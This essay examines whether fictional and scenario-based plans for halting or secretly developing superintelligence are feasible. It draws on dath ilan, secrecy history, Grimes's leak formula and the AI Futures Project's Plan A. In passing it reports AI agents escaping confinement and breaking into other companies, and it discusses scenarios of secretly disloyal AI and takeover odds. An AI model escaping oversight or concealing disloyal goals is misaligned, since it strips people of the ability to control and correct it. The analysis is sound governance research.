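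The complaint that we are handling AI badly may well be right, but the evidence for it has to come from our own world. In July 2026, agents that their developer meant to keep apart broke into other companies, which is a better reason to believe the complaint than anything a fictional Keeper does.

### Feasible for whom?

The argument from feasibility is more ambitious: a civilization of human beings halted dangerous technology for generations, so human beings can do it.

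Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Political Feasibility*, separate two questions that this argument conflates. The first is whether anything makes the outcome impossible, such as the laws of logic, physics or biology, and it has a yes or no answer. The second is how likely particular people are to bring the outcome about if they try. Its answer is a matter of degree and depends on softer obstacles, including economic conditions, institutions and culture, which people can change, but only over time.

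Dath ilan may help a little with the first question. Nothing in physics seems to forbid a long halt, and a detailed story may make that easier to see. On the second question, the story gives an answer for a billion dath ilani with one government. We want to know what would happen if Washington, Beijing and everyone else tried, and for the plan to succeed as it does in the story, at least six things must go right:

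- The Keepers are right about the danger and honest about it.
- The politicians accept a halt without hearing the reasons.
- No rival power carries on with the research.
- Almost everyone who works out the secret keeps it.
- The surveillance catches forbidden research, and nobody turns it against political opponents.
- The hidden project succeeds before the halt breaks down.

If each item on the list has a 99% chance of going right, given that the ones before it did, the whole plan has a 94% chance. At 80% each, that falls to 26%, and at 50% to less than 2%. Yudkowsky's stipulations push every item towards 99%, and some remove a difficulty entirely. For example, dath ilan has a world government, so it has no foreign rivals, which are what most worries people about a halt here. The AI Futures Project's Plan A is closer to our world in this respect, because it starts with the United States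 and China as separate countries.

The fourth item is hard to satisfy. Suppose one dath ilani in 10,000, or 100,000 people, independently works out that thinking machines are possible and dangerous. For a 90% chance that none of them ever tells the public, each can have only about a one in a million chance of doing so. A single leak might not end the secrecy, because other dath ilani might refuse to spread it. One defender suggested that people there who think of AI tell a Keeper, but this amounts to stipulating that almost nobody defects.

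It is also somewhat unclear what it means for a whole world to try. If thirty governments sincerely attempt a halt and five only pretend to, has the world tried and failed, or not really tried? Counting only sincere attempts makes a halt look more feasible, but part of the difficulty then lies in getting every government to be sincere. In the dath ilan story the assembly agrees, and the story doesn't explore that difficulty.

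The philosopher Charles Mills warned that idealizing can hide what needs attention. In *"Ideal Theory" as Ideology* (2005), he complained that political philosophers imagined societies with fair institutions and citizens who obeyed just rules, and then had little to say about racial oppression. Their starting assumptions left no place for it, even though they didn't deny it existed and for many people it was the most important fact about justice in their society.

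Dath ilan has an unusually literal version of this problem, because it has hidden its own history. Governance has put away the old books and mothballed the old cities, so readers don't find out how the separate countries gave up their armies, who lost power when one government took over, or what happened to people who objected. Those are the things a reformer on Earth would most want to know. Yudkowsky and Ravid note that the missing history also helps the storytelling, because characters from dath ilan who arrive in worse-run worlds have little idea what to expect and must learn from experience.

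### Why keep it secret?

Some of the best criticism of dath ilan accepts its idealized citizens and asks why they need secrecy. If people there are so good at coordinating, one reader asked, why not tell them that powerful AI is possible and dangerous, and trust them not to build it? The reader thought that neither secrecy nor open restraint was practical on Earth, but that dath ilan's supposed strengths would help much more with restraint than with secrecy.

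Building an advanced AI is harder than leaking a secret because it takes chips, electricity and usually a large team. If dath ilani are so reliable that only one in a million would leak, even fewer should defy a public ban on building AI, and the surveillance is meant to catch those who do. This weakens the objection that even a tiny number of reckless people in a population of a billion could be fatal.

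A better defence of secrecy is that it protects against honest mistakes. Someone who leaks the secret knows they are breaking a rule, but a builder may sincerely believe she has found a safe design. If she persuades her neighbours, good intentions won't stop them. This is a real advantage, although a society with good forecasters and a habit of checking its reasoning should be able to restrain her in other ways.

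Secrecy also fits badly with the rest of the plan. Another critic pointed out that in a free market, the company with the fastest computers drives the others out of business, so stopping progress in chips requires every company to hold back, which people would notice. The narrator of the 2014 post notices only after reaching Earth that computing at home had stalled about ten years before he left. It seems unlikely that a billion people with an average IQ of 143, all trained to spot gaps in a story, would take so long. By Sugden's standard for a credible world, it is a warning sign when characters are brilliant in most of the plot but incurious where the plot needs them to be. A defender replied that taboos can be strong, and that even on Earth people discuss some world-changing ideas only quietly, but a taboo on a subject is much easier to hide than a halt in computing progress.

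Brennan's *dark ilan* takes the secrecy to a comic extreme. Vellam, a former cheese inspector, has worked out the truth about AI and now lives in the secret laboratory. He begins to wonder why the Keepers have hidden all of history, since they could conceal how fast computers improve by hiding only the century or two before the first computer. A Keeper eventually admits to a second secret, involving alien superintelligences, magic and cats that can think. The AI secret was partly a test of character for people who found it.

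The parody is fiction too, so it's no evidence that real guardians would behave like this. But it shows a weakness in how dath ilan's citizens reason. They see missing books, halted research and Keepers who won't explain themselves, and many conclude that wise people are managing some danger. They would see the same things if the Keepers were hiding a different danger or protecting their own power, so these observations are almost no evidence about whether the secret is good or bad. Asking the Keepers doesn't help much, because Brennan's Keepers swear never to lie but may mislead people with technically true statements.

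The annual rehearsals of rebellion don't solve this. In *Planecrash*, Civilization spends more on making sure it could defeat a corrupt military than on the military itself, counting the festivals. That would help against soldiers in the street, but not against a dishonest forecast that looked honest, because nobody would know it was time to rebel.

### Aiming for something we won't reach

A person could accept all this and still say that dath ilan shows how we could improve. We may never match it, but we could become more like it, with more honest forecasting, clearer responsibility and better habits of cooperation.

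The philosopher David Estlund argues in *Utopophobia* (2020) that a theory of justice isn't mistaken just because people are unlikely to live up to it. A man who could easily stop cheating his customers may still have a duty to stop, even if he never will. Political philosophers who lower their standards to match what people will probably do may excuse bad behaviour.

Estlund's argument answers critics who dismiss every ideal as unrealistic, but it covers only part of dath ilan. Officials in our world could keep their promises and disclose their mistakes, so we can fairly blame them when they don't, but we can't blame people for having an IQ below 143. The argument also concerns what justice requires, not whether a demanding plan would be safe to start when the people involved won't do their part.

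The philosopher A. John Simmons (2010), in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory*, replied to Sen's mountain comparison that the higher of two small peaks may be the wrong one to climb if it lies on no path to the highest. For example, a country might reduce the risk from AI this year by letting one company take over all its rivals, then find that the company had become too powerful for any government to control. Having a long-term goal in mind could have helped it avoid this. Simmons is right that the next step should take later steps into account, but this requires some idea of where each step leads. Gerald Gaus pointed out in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016) that we know much more about societies similar to our own than about very different ones. Dath ilan is very different from our society, and its author has hidden how it came to be that way.

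Some readers have tried to describe how our civilization could become more like the idealized one. One proposed getting a single US state, such as New Hampshire, to legalise serious prediction markets. Voters would look up whether a candidate was likely to reduce unemployment, politicians would have to do things that worked, and governments would eventually become competent enough to agree not to build dangerous AI. Others objected that institutions resist change, and that people who lose money or elections because of the markets would lobby to ban them.

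The same reader suggested that people could bet on the end of the world. For example, Bob gives Alice $50,000 now, and if the world still exists in five years, she gives him $200,000. Ignoring interest, the bet is good for Alice if she thinks there is more than a 75% chance that the world will end, and good for Bob if he thinks the chance is lower. But if Alice believes the world will probably end, she has little reason to save $200,000, so Bob should worry about getting paid. Alice could leave collateral with a third party, but that would tie up money she wanted to spend before the end. In dath ilan, Alice would keep her word, but in our world the market would need a good deal of the trust it was supposed to build before it could start.

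### Secrecy without the Keepers

Moving towards an ideal can also make things worse. In economic theory, an economy must meet a set of conditions to reach the best outcome. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956) that if one of these conditions can't be met, meeting all the others is, in general, no longer the best thing to do.

Suppose a monopoly makes 40 tonnes of a chemical a day, and each tonne does $60 of damage to a river. Textbooks treat competition as one of the conditions for the best outcome, and breaking up the monopoly would raise output to 80 tonnes as the new companies cut prices. The extra 40 tonnes are worth an average of $40 each to buyers and cost $20 each to make, so without the pollution, society would gain $800 a day. But they also do $2,400 of damage, which would leave society $1,600 a day worse off. Breaking up the monopoly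 would benefit society only if another reform, such as a tax of $60 a tonne, were already in place.

Sen gives a simpler example. Someone who likes red wine best and white wine second may dislike a mixture of the two, even though the mixture is closer to red wine than white wine is.

Secrecy about AI can work in the same way. Suppose that a dangerous discovery could lead to disaster if someone outside the government misuses it or if officials mishandle it. If everyone knows about it, the chance of misuse is 20% with a reckless public and 4% with a careful one. Secrecy cuts those chances by three-quarters. If it is secret, the chance of mishandling is 40% with ordinary officials and 4% with trustworthy ones. Openness cuts those chances by three-quarters, because outsiders catch mistakes. The table adds the two risks together. All the numbers are invented.

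| Public | Officials | Risk if open | Risk if secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Trustworthy | 5% | 5% |
| Reckless | Trustworthy | 21% | 9% |
| Careful | Ordinary | 14% | 41% |
| Reckless | Ordinary | 30% | 45% |

With these numbers, secrecy helps only where the public is reckless and the officials are trustworthy. Dath ilan's citizens are as carefully selected and educated as any population in fiction, so it belongs nearer the top row, where secrecy gains nothing, as the forum reader objected. Earth is probably nearer the bottom row. Copying dath ilan's secrecy would make a government here more like dath ilan, but would also raise its risk of disaster from 30% to 45%.

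Different numbers could favour secrecy on Earth. In this model, secrecy is better whenever the public is more likely to misuse an open discovery than officials are to mishandle a secret one. That may well be true of the detailed recipe for a pandemic virus. It is less plausible for the existence of an entire AI project, whose managers would have to make a series of difficult judgements with nobody outside to correct them.

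*Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* makes this case about real AI companies, where AGI means AI with the full range of human abilities. In a secret project, only a few company leaders and selected officials from the US executive branch would read the safety reports and decide which warnings to take seriously and which solutions cost too much. The essay compares this with the Manhattan Project, where some physicists worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. After doing the calculations and debating them, they correctly concluded that it was safe. The essay predicts that an AGI project will have arguments with equally high stakes. Dath ilan can leave such arguments to the Keepers because Yudkowsky wrote the Keepers as trustworthy.

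Estlund's example of two surgeons, Slice and Patch, illustrates this danger. Only they can save a patient, and to do so Slice has to cut and Patch has to stitch the wound. They ought to operate, but if Patch is going to play golf instead, Slice should not cut. A government that sets up a secret project before it has officials fit to run one is like Slice starting to cut when Patch is not going to stitch.

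Some of dath ilan's other institutions pass the same test, and some fail. A Keeper protects the head of the military from dismissal, which is valuable if the general is refusing to fire on a crowd. But in a country without Keepers, a general whom no politician can dismiss might be planning a coup. Other rules were designed for officials who might abuse their power. Dath ilan requires someone to log and review every use of official power, and it requires each regulation to have a living Legislator who has read it aloud and takes the blame if it goes wrong. These rules would need adapting, since a real legislator might look for a scapegoat, but a reformer could try them in one city with its existing officials.

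## How do stories of secret projects compare with the record of real secrets?

In the story of dath ilan, a hidden project depends on a great many insiders keeping a dangerous idea from everyone else for generations. Historians can check whether people keep secrets this well, because real governments have also run large secret projects and many of their records are now open. Readers can look up how long those secrets lasted and what ended them.

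How closely stories of secret projects match the record depends on what the government wanted to hide. Suppose a government builds a military laboratory in a desert. It might want to hide the laboratory's existence, its purpose, its methods, or the fact that what it is making is possible. A farmer who sees lorries go through the gate every morning knows only that the laboratory exists.

The table compares four real projects. The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs. Bletchley Park was Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, discovered public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. Biopreparat was a Soviet network of institutes that developed biological weapons behind a civilian front.

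| Project | Existence | Purpose | Methods | Underlying idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–45 | Known around the sites and to some in Washington | Secret from the public until August 1945, but not from Moscow | Partly published in August 1945; Soviet spies already had much more | Public since 1939 |
| Bletchley Park, 1939–45 | Neighbours knew of some government office | Secret from Germany throughout the war and from most of the British public until 1974, but not from Moscow | Some secret until 2000 | Public for centuries |
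| GCHQ's discovery, 1970–74 | Secret until 1997 | Secret until 1997 | Secret until outsiders found them in 1976–77 | Secret until outsiders found it in 1976 |
| Biopreparat, from 1974 | Public, as a civilian enterprise | Secret from the West until a defection in 1989 | Mostly secret until insiders defected | Public for decades |

Only GCHQ had an underlying idea to hide. James Ellis worked out in 1970 that secure messages didn't require a shared key, and Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. Nobody leaked either discovery, but in 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman independently arrived at Ellis's idea and published it in the United States. A method like Cocks's followed a year later. GCHQ had the idea to itself for only six years, although it kept its earlier discovery secret for 27. Someone among dath ilan's billion clever people could likewise rediscover a hidden idea,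 even if every insider stayed loyal.

### Half a million workers

The historian Wellerstein (2013) estimated in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* that the project had employed about half a million people by August 1945, or one American in 250, with 125,310 employed at its peak. Most of these workers didn't know what they were building, so they had no secret to tell, although people often cite the project as proof that a huge group can keep one. Many were shocked to learn what they had been working on when the first bomb fell, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation.

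Even so, counterintelligence agents handled more than 1,500 cases of information reaching unauthorised people, the Federation of American Scientists reported in *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). Most seem to have been accidents. Some were false alarms. In 1943, agents investigated several Protestant ministers in the South who were preaching about the devastating energy in tiny quantities of uranium-235. The sermons turned out to come from a harmless pamphlet distributed by a Bible college in Chicago.

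In March 1944, the *Cleveland Press* printed an account of a fenced "mystery city" in New Mexico by John Raper, a columnist who had come across the story on holiday. Raper named Los Alamos and its scientific director, Robert Oppenheimer, and mentioned rumours of huge explosions and that Oppenheimer was building a beam to stop the engines of German planes. Wellerstein (2013), in *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks*, recounts that the project's head, General Leslie Groves, considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific, until he learned that Raper was in his sixties. The article had exposed the laboratory's existence but not its purpose, and the Germans and Japanese don't seem to have made use of it. Wellerstein attributes this partly to luck.

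The Soviet Union had much more success, because Klaus Fuchs and David Greenglass passed it information from inside the Manhattan Project. *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) describes a page from the project's own history, written in 1944, which recorded that prompt action had stopped any substantial amount of information from getting out. People who guard a secret may therefore not know that it has leaked.

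Efforts to keep a secret can also reveal it. According to Scientific Russia, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed in 1942 that articles on nuclear physics had vanished from foreign journals, concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Dath ilan's stalled computer industry is a similar clue, which any of its billion people might notice.

Bletchley Park and Biopreparat fit the same pattern. About 9,000 people worked at Bletchley at its peak, and one of them, John Cairncross, gave decoded German messages to Moscow. In Britain the secret held for almost three decades after the war, and many veterans didn't even tell their husbands or wives. Biopreparat, which employed about 30,000 people by its former deputy head's account, stayed secret for some fifteen years, until Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain. It stayed secret even after anthrax escaped from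 a related military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some prominent Western scientists found that plausible.

### The secrets nobody has heard about

Any list like this leaves out the secrets that governments are still keeping. A historian listing secret discoveries in 1990 would have omitted GCHQ's and could not have noticed the gap. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, draws on the philosopher David Coady to make this point against the common claim that secret plots usually come out. Nobody can give an example of a secret that has never come out, whether there are none or ten thousand, so the lack of examples has a likelihood ratio of 1.

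The bias can be large. Suppose governments start 100 secret projects, of which 20 come to light after about five years and 80 never do. Someone who studies only the known cases will find that every project was exposed quickly, even though most stay secret.

Declassified archives make the sample of known secrets a little more representative, because they add secrets that governments chose to reveal, such as GCHQ's earlier invention of public-key cryptography, to those that leaked. But governments also choose which files to open. Fame biases the sample in the opposite direction from leaks, toward secrets that lasted, since people write books about Bletchley partly because its staff kept quiet for so long. Famous cases can therefore show that a kind of secret is possible, but not how often such secrets last.

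### A formula for secrets

The physicist David Robert Grimes tried to put numbers on the problem in order to test conspiracy theories, such as the belief that NASA faked the Moon landings. In the model that Grimes (2016) presented in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, *N* people share a secret, each has the same small chance *p* of giving it away in any year, and a single leak exposes everything. The chance of exposure within *t* years is

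L = 1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)ᴺ])

Here (1 − p)ᴺ is the chance that all *N* people stay silent for a year, so the expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one of them doesn't. The exponential function, exp, converts that yearly chance into the chance that the secret survives *t* years.

Grimes estimated *p* from three exposed secrets, assuming that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did.

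| Secret | People | Years | Estimated *p* per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The PRISM internet surveillance programme at the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men's syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| Unsound forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

He used the lowest figure so that the estimate would favor the conspirators. For a hoax known to all 411,000 people who worked for NASA in 1965, the formula gives a 95% chance of exposure within 3.7 years.

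The paper had a mathematical error, which readers spotted within days. In cases where the number of insiders fell as they died, Grimes had applied the low rate of exposure at the end to the whole period. His graphs therefore showed the chance that a secret had already been exposed falling over time, which is impossible. A reader called nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, compared this to dead patients coming back to life. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the formula for changing numbers of insiders with one that adds up the risk year by year. His main results didn't change because they assumed a constant number of insiders, and Grimes (2021) used the same constant again in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*.

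The corrected formula has another oddity. The term in square brackets can never exceed 1, so the formula allows at most one expected leak a year, however many people know. It would give a secret shared by a billion people a 37% chance of lasting a year. The formula's exact figures for huge groups are therefore unreliable, but the error overstates their chance of keeping a secret, so it doesn't make a Moon hoax more plausible.

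Grimes's summary also overstates his results. He wrote that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more "quickly become untenable", but his threshold was a 5% risk of exposure. By his formula, 1,000 people have a 96% chance of keeping a secret for ten years, and the chance of exposure reaches 50% only after about 170 years.

Critics have concentrated on where the constant comes from. It is based on only three cases, one of which gives a figure some sixty times the others. All three are secrets that came out, so the selection problem applies, as Grimes acknowledged. Dentith (2019), in *Conspiracy theories on the basis of the evidence*, objects that the people who exposed them weren't conspirators but worried outsiders or colleagues who had stumbled on the wrongdoing. Dentith also notes that Grimes counts everyone at an institution as an insider. This lowers *p* in the NSA case, which makes secrets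 look easier to keep, but it makes a NASA hoax look harder to keep secret, because the hoax might have needed only a few hundred people who knew the truth.

Hagen adds that a leak often exposes nothing. In 2006, AT&T technician Mark Klein said publicly that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data, and little came of it. When Edward Snowden came forward seven years later, he had documents. This is the most damaging criticism, since it means that *p* is the chance that someone not only talks but also has proof and gets people to care.

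Hagen's argument that the Tuskegee study proves Grimes's analysis invalid is weaker. The study began in 1932 and lasted 40 years, but Grimes counted only the 25 after penicillin became the obvious treatment. A secret of 40 years is still consistent with the analysis, because Grimes's own formula gives 6,700 people about a one in three chance of keeping one that long. Counting all 40 years would lower the Tuskegee estimate of *p* from 4.2 to 2.6 in a million. Bletchley is also consistent with the formula, which gives 9,000 people about a 35% chance of keeping a secret for 29 years.

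### A million people for fifty years

These numbers can test a story of mass secrecy. Suppose that a million people share a secret and the author wants it to have a 90% chance of lasting 50 years. Together they have 50 million person-years in which to slip. If they act independently and one leak is fatal, the yearly leak rate per person must satisfy

(1 − p)^50,000,000 = 0.9, so p ≈ 0.105 / 50,000,000 ≈ 2.1 in a billion.

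Grimes's formula gives the same answer to two significant figures. His estimate of the yearly chance that any one person exposes the secret, drawn from real cases and chosen to favour the conspirators, was about 4 in a million. That estimate is uncertain, but it would have to be roughly 1,900 times too high for the story to work as told.

An author can make a long-kept secret more plausible by assuming that it can survive a leak. If the Manhattan Project's 1,500 leak cases occurred over about two years among roughly 100,000 workers, there were 7 or 8 a year for every 1,000 people. At that rate, a million people would produce 375,000 leaks in 50 years. For the secret to have a 90% chance of lasting that long, each leak could have only about one chance in 3.6 million of exposing it. The Manhattan Project's leaks had to stay harmless for only a few years, with censors at work and a public that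 was mostly on its side.

The author can instead limit the number of insiders by giving most of the million people work they don't understand. Groves did this on the Manhattan Project, and it is the most realistic of the author's options. But it suits factory work better than research, and dath ilan's researchers have to understand the danger to work on it.

The assumption that each person keeps or leaks a secret independently of the others is also doubtful. According to the official history that FAS quotes, people protected the Manhattan Project's secrets largely out of "patriotism, loyalty to the fighting men" and the belief that silence would help to win the war. Shared reasons like these can stop applying to everyone at once. Bletchley's veterans kept quiet for decades, then many began to talk within a few years of F. W. Winterbotham's book *The Ultra Secret* (1974).

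Suppose there is a 90% chance that the insiders' trust in their leaders holds for 50 years and nobody talks, and a 10% chance that it collapses and 10,000 people talk. The secret still has a 90% chance of lasting, but the expected number of leaks is 1,000. If the insiders acted independently, the same chance of secrecy would require an expected number of about 0.1. Ordinary people could therefore keep the secret if their shared loyalty almost never breaks. This is easier to imagine than a million nearly flawless insiders, and probably closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind. But the loyalty is still stipulated, and a reader can ask whether it would survive a scandal, a lost election or a bad Keeper.

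### Would a secret AI project stay secret?

The arguments about real AI companies concern much smaller and shorter secrets than the Moon hoax, and the same arithmetic suggests they would probably be kept. The Moon hoax is therefore a poor basis for assuming that they would come out. Suppose 1,000 people know that a company's AI has begun to improve itself rapidly and need to hide it for six months. Even at the highest of Grimes's three rates, the chance of exposure is about 10%, and with 50 people it is under 1%.

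In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, guesses that companies typically announce a new AI capability three to nine months after achieving it. He predicts that company leaders will lengthen this delay because they fear a public backlash and faster rivals. During that time, he warns, only a few dozen people would be checking whether the AI was trustworthy.

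There is evidence that AI companies hold things back, as these stories suppose, and that they divide up knowledge as Groves did on the Manhattan Project. Reuters reported in November 2023 on an OpenAI project called Q*, aimed at better reasoning, and the company released its first reasoning model ten months later. In July 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was restricting which of its own staff could learn about sensitive algorithms and new products. But methods seem hard to keep secret once a product is on sale. OpenAI hid its reasoning model's full chain of thought, yet about four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model and a paper explaining its training.

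Kokotajlo also argues that secrecy would mislead the American public rather than foreign rivals. He expects Beijing to find out about an American project whether or not the public does, just as Stalin found out about the Manhattan Project while it was hidden from Congress. Bletchley Park supports his argument, since Moscow had a source there too. Biopreparat is evidence against it, because the Soviet Union, a closed society, hid that weapons programme from the West for some fifteen years. These cases suggest that an American project may be easier to spy on than a Chinese one, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that both sides would discover cheating equally fast.

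Other steps in the argument rest on the story. Kokotajlo imagines company leaders bringing the president in on the secret, so that when an employee blows the whistle, the president's first thought is "Traitor!" The scene is believable, and the US government did charge Snowden under the Espionage Act, but a different president might thank the employee, and we can't tell from the scene which reaction is more likely. The essay refers readers to the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, for how a secret project would end in disaster. The writers chose to make the AI secretly disloyal in that ending, but the general worry that fewer reviewers catch fewer mistakes doesn't depend on it.

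He wants companies to publish their best internal test results, let at least 10,000 outside researchers study the models, and post their safety arguments for anyone to criticise. He used to think this openness would speed up the race, but now believes rivals are already racing about as hard as they can. One commenter objected that openness wouldn't spread power, because whoever sets the AI's goals would still have it, whether that is a company's leaders or a president who takes over from them. The objection doesn't undermine the case for more reviewers, but publishing a safety argument doesn't let its readers decide whether it is accepted.

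The main question in a forum debate about secret intelligence explosions (periods in which AI rapidly improves AI) was who the insiders would be. One participant, who thought they were feasible, asked readers to imagine working on a secret military project in North Korea, unable to leave, with every conversation monitored and regular lie-detector tests. Few human researchers would put up with this or do good work under it. But AI workers can't go home, and a company can read their messages and erase their memories. If AIs replace most of the staff, *N*, the number of human insiders, falls to a few dozen.

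This intuition pump assumes that an AI never escapes confinement. OpenAI's agents did escape in July 2026, and outside investigators ended up inside the company. The agents weren't trying to reveal anything, but that sort of attention could expose a secret project. Replacing people with AI removes some potential leakers but adds a new way to be found out, and nobody yet knows which effect is larger.

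Critics in the debate said that the data centres would be impossible to hide, which is true of the buildings but not of what they are used for. A Stargate site being built for OpenAI is much larger than a football field, and anyone can buy satellite photographs of it. Images taken from above can sometimes show equipment too. In 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center published aerial images showing 35 gas turbines at xAI's data centre in Memphis, when the company had applied for a permit for 15. But a data centre where an AI is answering customers' questions looks much the same from above as one where an AI is designing its own successor. Los Alamos in 1944 was likewise visible, though its purpose was secret. A company could also build everything in public before it had anything to hide.

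The lab staff who petitioned the US government in July 2026 showed that many employees are willing to speak out together. It is less certain that anyone would believe a warning from them. An engineer's post saying that the intelligence explosion had started would sound much like the industry's advertising, and participants in the debate thought that she would need logs, internal papers or a large volume of correspondence to be believed. Klein's and Snowden's experiences suggest that they were right. A company that wanted to keep its secret might therefore do better to guard its documents than to stop its staff from talking.

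## What can a detailed scenario or a role-played exercise show about governance?

There are no earlier halts to compare with a story about halting superintelligence, whereas historians can compare a story about a secret project with real ones. Some researchers try to make up for this with detail, writing out a possible future year by year and asking at each step what the people in it would do next. Others assign the roles to separate players and watch what happens.

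### A forecast and a recommendation

The AI Futures Project has published two long scenarios. *AI 2027*, from April 2025, was a forecast. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own AI research, and superintelligence follows within the year. OpenBrain's managers can't tell whether their best system, Agent-4, shares their goals. They may lose control of it if they keep using it, but shutting it down would hand the lead to DeepCent, a Chinese rival two months behind. The story has two endings. In one, the race continues and humanity dies out. In the other, the company slows down, but a few people end up with enormous power.

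*AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) is a recommendation. Its lead author, Thomas Larsen, said in Axios' *First look* (2026) that he wants the development of superintelligence to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

Neither scenario's timeline is its authors' joint best guess. When the group started writing *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo gave roughly even odds that events would move at least as fast as in the scenario. By the time they finished, his median date for AI with the full range of human abilities was 2028, and the other authors' medians ranged from 2031 to 2035 (Hamamoto 2026, *What Is AI 2040?*). The published scenario was therefore faster than every author's median forecast.

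### How Plan A works

In the scenario, AI is the biggest issue in the 2028 presidential election. The next year, the president declares that the race to superintelligence must end and proposes a deal to China. China accepts because its leaders fear unemployment, unrest, AI that nobody controls, and what the United States might do if it got superintelligence first. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and contributed to both scenarios, adds that China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be in its favour.

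The two governments don't trust each other, so they begin with rules that are crude but easy to check. They pause all new training, but companies keep running existing models for customers. Chipmakers and owners of large data centres publicly declare their big sales and purchases. Each government sends inspectors to the other's sites, and engineers install devices that would reveal new training. Most other countries join by the end of the year.

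Research restarts in 2030, more slowly and in the open. Companies must publish how they train their models, but customers' conversations stay private. Dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders. In 2035, once AI matches the top human experts in every field, governments pause research again to work out how to make AI trustworthy. By 2040 they think they have succeeded, and they hand over so much to AI systems that people could no longer shut them all down. Careful work towards superintelligence resumes.

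A government might sign a deal, wait and then start racing again with far more chips than it had when it signed. Kokotajlo reckons that a race after a broken deal could use ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as one without any deal. The proposed answer, called "mutually assured compute destruction", is to put the new data centres where the other side can reach them. China builds in Canada and the United States builds in Mongolia. If the deal collapses, American and Canadian forces move to seize the Chinese sites, and China destroys its chips rather than lose them. The same happens in Mongolia with the roles reversed. Each government could also hold a switch that disables the other's new data centres. Defection would then return both sides to roughly where they were before the deal.

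### What the inspectors would have to find

About 99% of the computing power that matters for AI sits in large data centres that their owners could declare, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo. Likewise, in the scenario, after a year of declarations and inspections, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1%. Hamamoto traced another often-quoted figure, 98.5%, to Alexander's blog post.

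In the scenario, 0.001% of the world's computing power equals about 2,800 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so 1% equals about 2.8 million. A covert project with that many chips is still expected to fail, because the declared total grows so quickly, reaching the equivalent of 60 billion H100s by 2034. A hidden stock that stayed at 2.8 million would then be less than 1/20,000 of the declared total.

That reasoning fails if somebody finds a way to train a dangerous AI on very little hardware. The fictional governments try to prevent this by steering companies towards bigger computers and away from better algorithms, since they can switch off a data centre but can't recall a leaked algorithm. One reader of the launch post on AI Futures Project's scenario wanted to restrict what researchers may tell each other as well. An author replied that this would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI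 was safe. The group also admits in *Additional research for Plan A* that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

Verification looks cheap compared with the data centres it would monitor. Kokotajlo's team puts the initial hardware at under $10 billion, plus 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre, which is $20 million to $200 million for a $20 billion data centre. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates 0.2% to 1.5%, or up to $300 million for the same data centre, for one method alone, copying some of the traffic between chips so that inspectors can examine it.

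Readiness is a bigger worry than money. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the project's own assessment lists core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. Yet in the scenario, the world goes from prototypes to near-total coverage in about three years.

### The authors' own odds

The people who wrote the Plan A scenario think it probably won't happen. The interview summary gives the chance of "Plan A (or something like it)" as 5–20%, while the individual estimates published with the scenario range from 3% to 15%. The wider description may account for the difference. Kokotajlo has also changed his mind about how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan, according to Lawfare's *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040*.

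Even if Plan A does happen, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. In the estimates published with the scenario, individual authors are more pessimistic, putting the chance of an AI takeover under the plan at between 19% and 30%. They recommend it because they think the alternatives are worse. Eli Lifland, another author, compared the alternatives assuming the United States attempts each one from early 2029.

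| Plan | What happens | Lifland's chance of avoiding AI takeover | Authors' odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China slow down under inspection | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | The US sabotages China's AI projects to gain time | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | The US regulates its own companies | 45% | 8–25% |
| C | The leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 40% | 10–20% |
| D | Companies race at nearly full speed | 25% | 25–50% |

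Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, but he is confident that Plan A beats Plans B, C and D. The authors are less sure about Plan S, an indefinite halt, which they think might be better than Plan A. They worry that the halt would collapse within a decade or so, before anyone had learned how to build superintelligence safely.

### What the detail is for

AI Futures Project defends its method by arguing that a story can reveal problems that a vague plan hides. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* gives an example from one of the group's own drafts, in which the United States and China agreed to a pause before AI could outperform the best human programmers. The group then noticed that the agreement depended on verification equipment that didn't exist yet. It added an emergency programme earlier in the story to develop the equipment, and moved verification research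 up its list of things for governments to do now.

Someone who wrote only "the two countries should agree to a verified pause" could have missed that some things have to be ready before others, because that sentence includes no dates.

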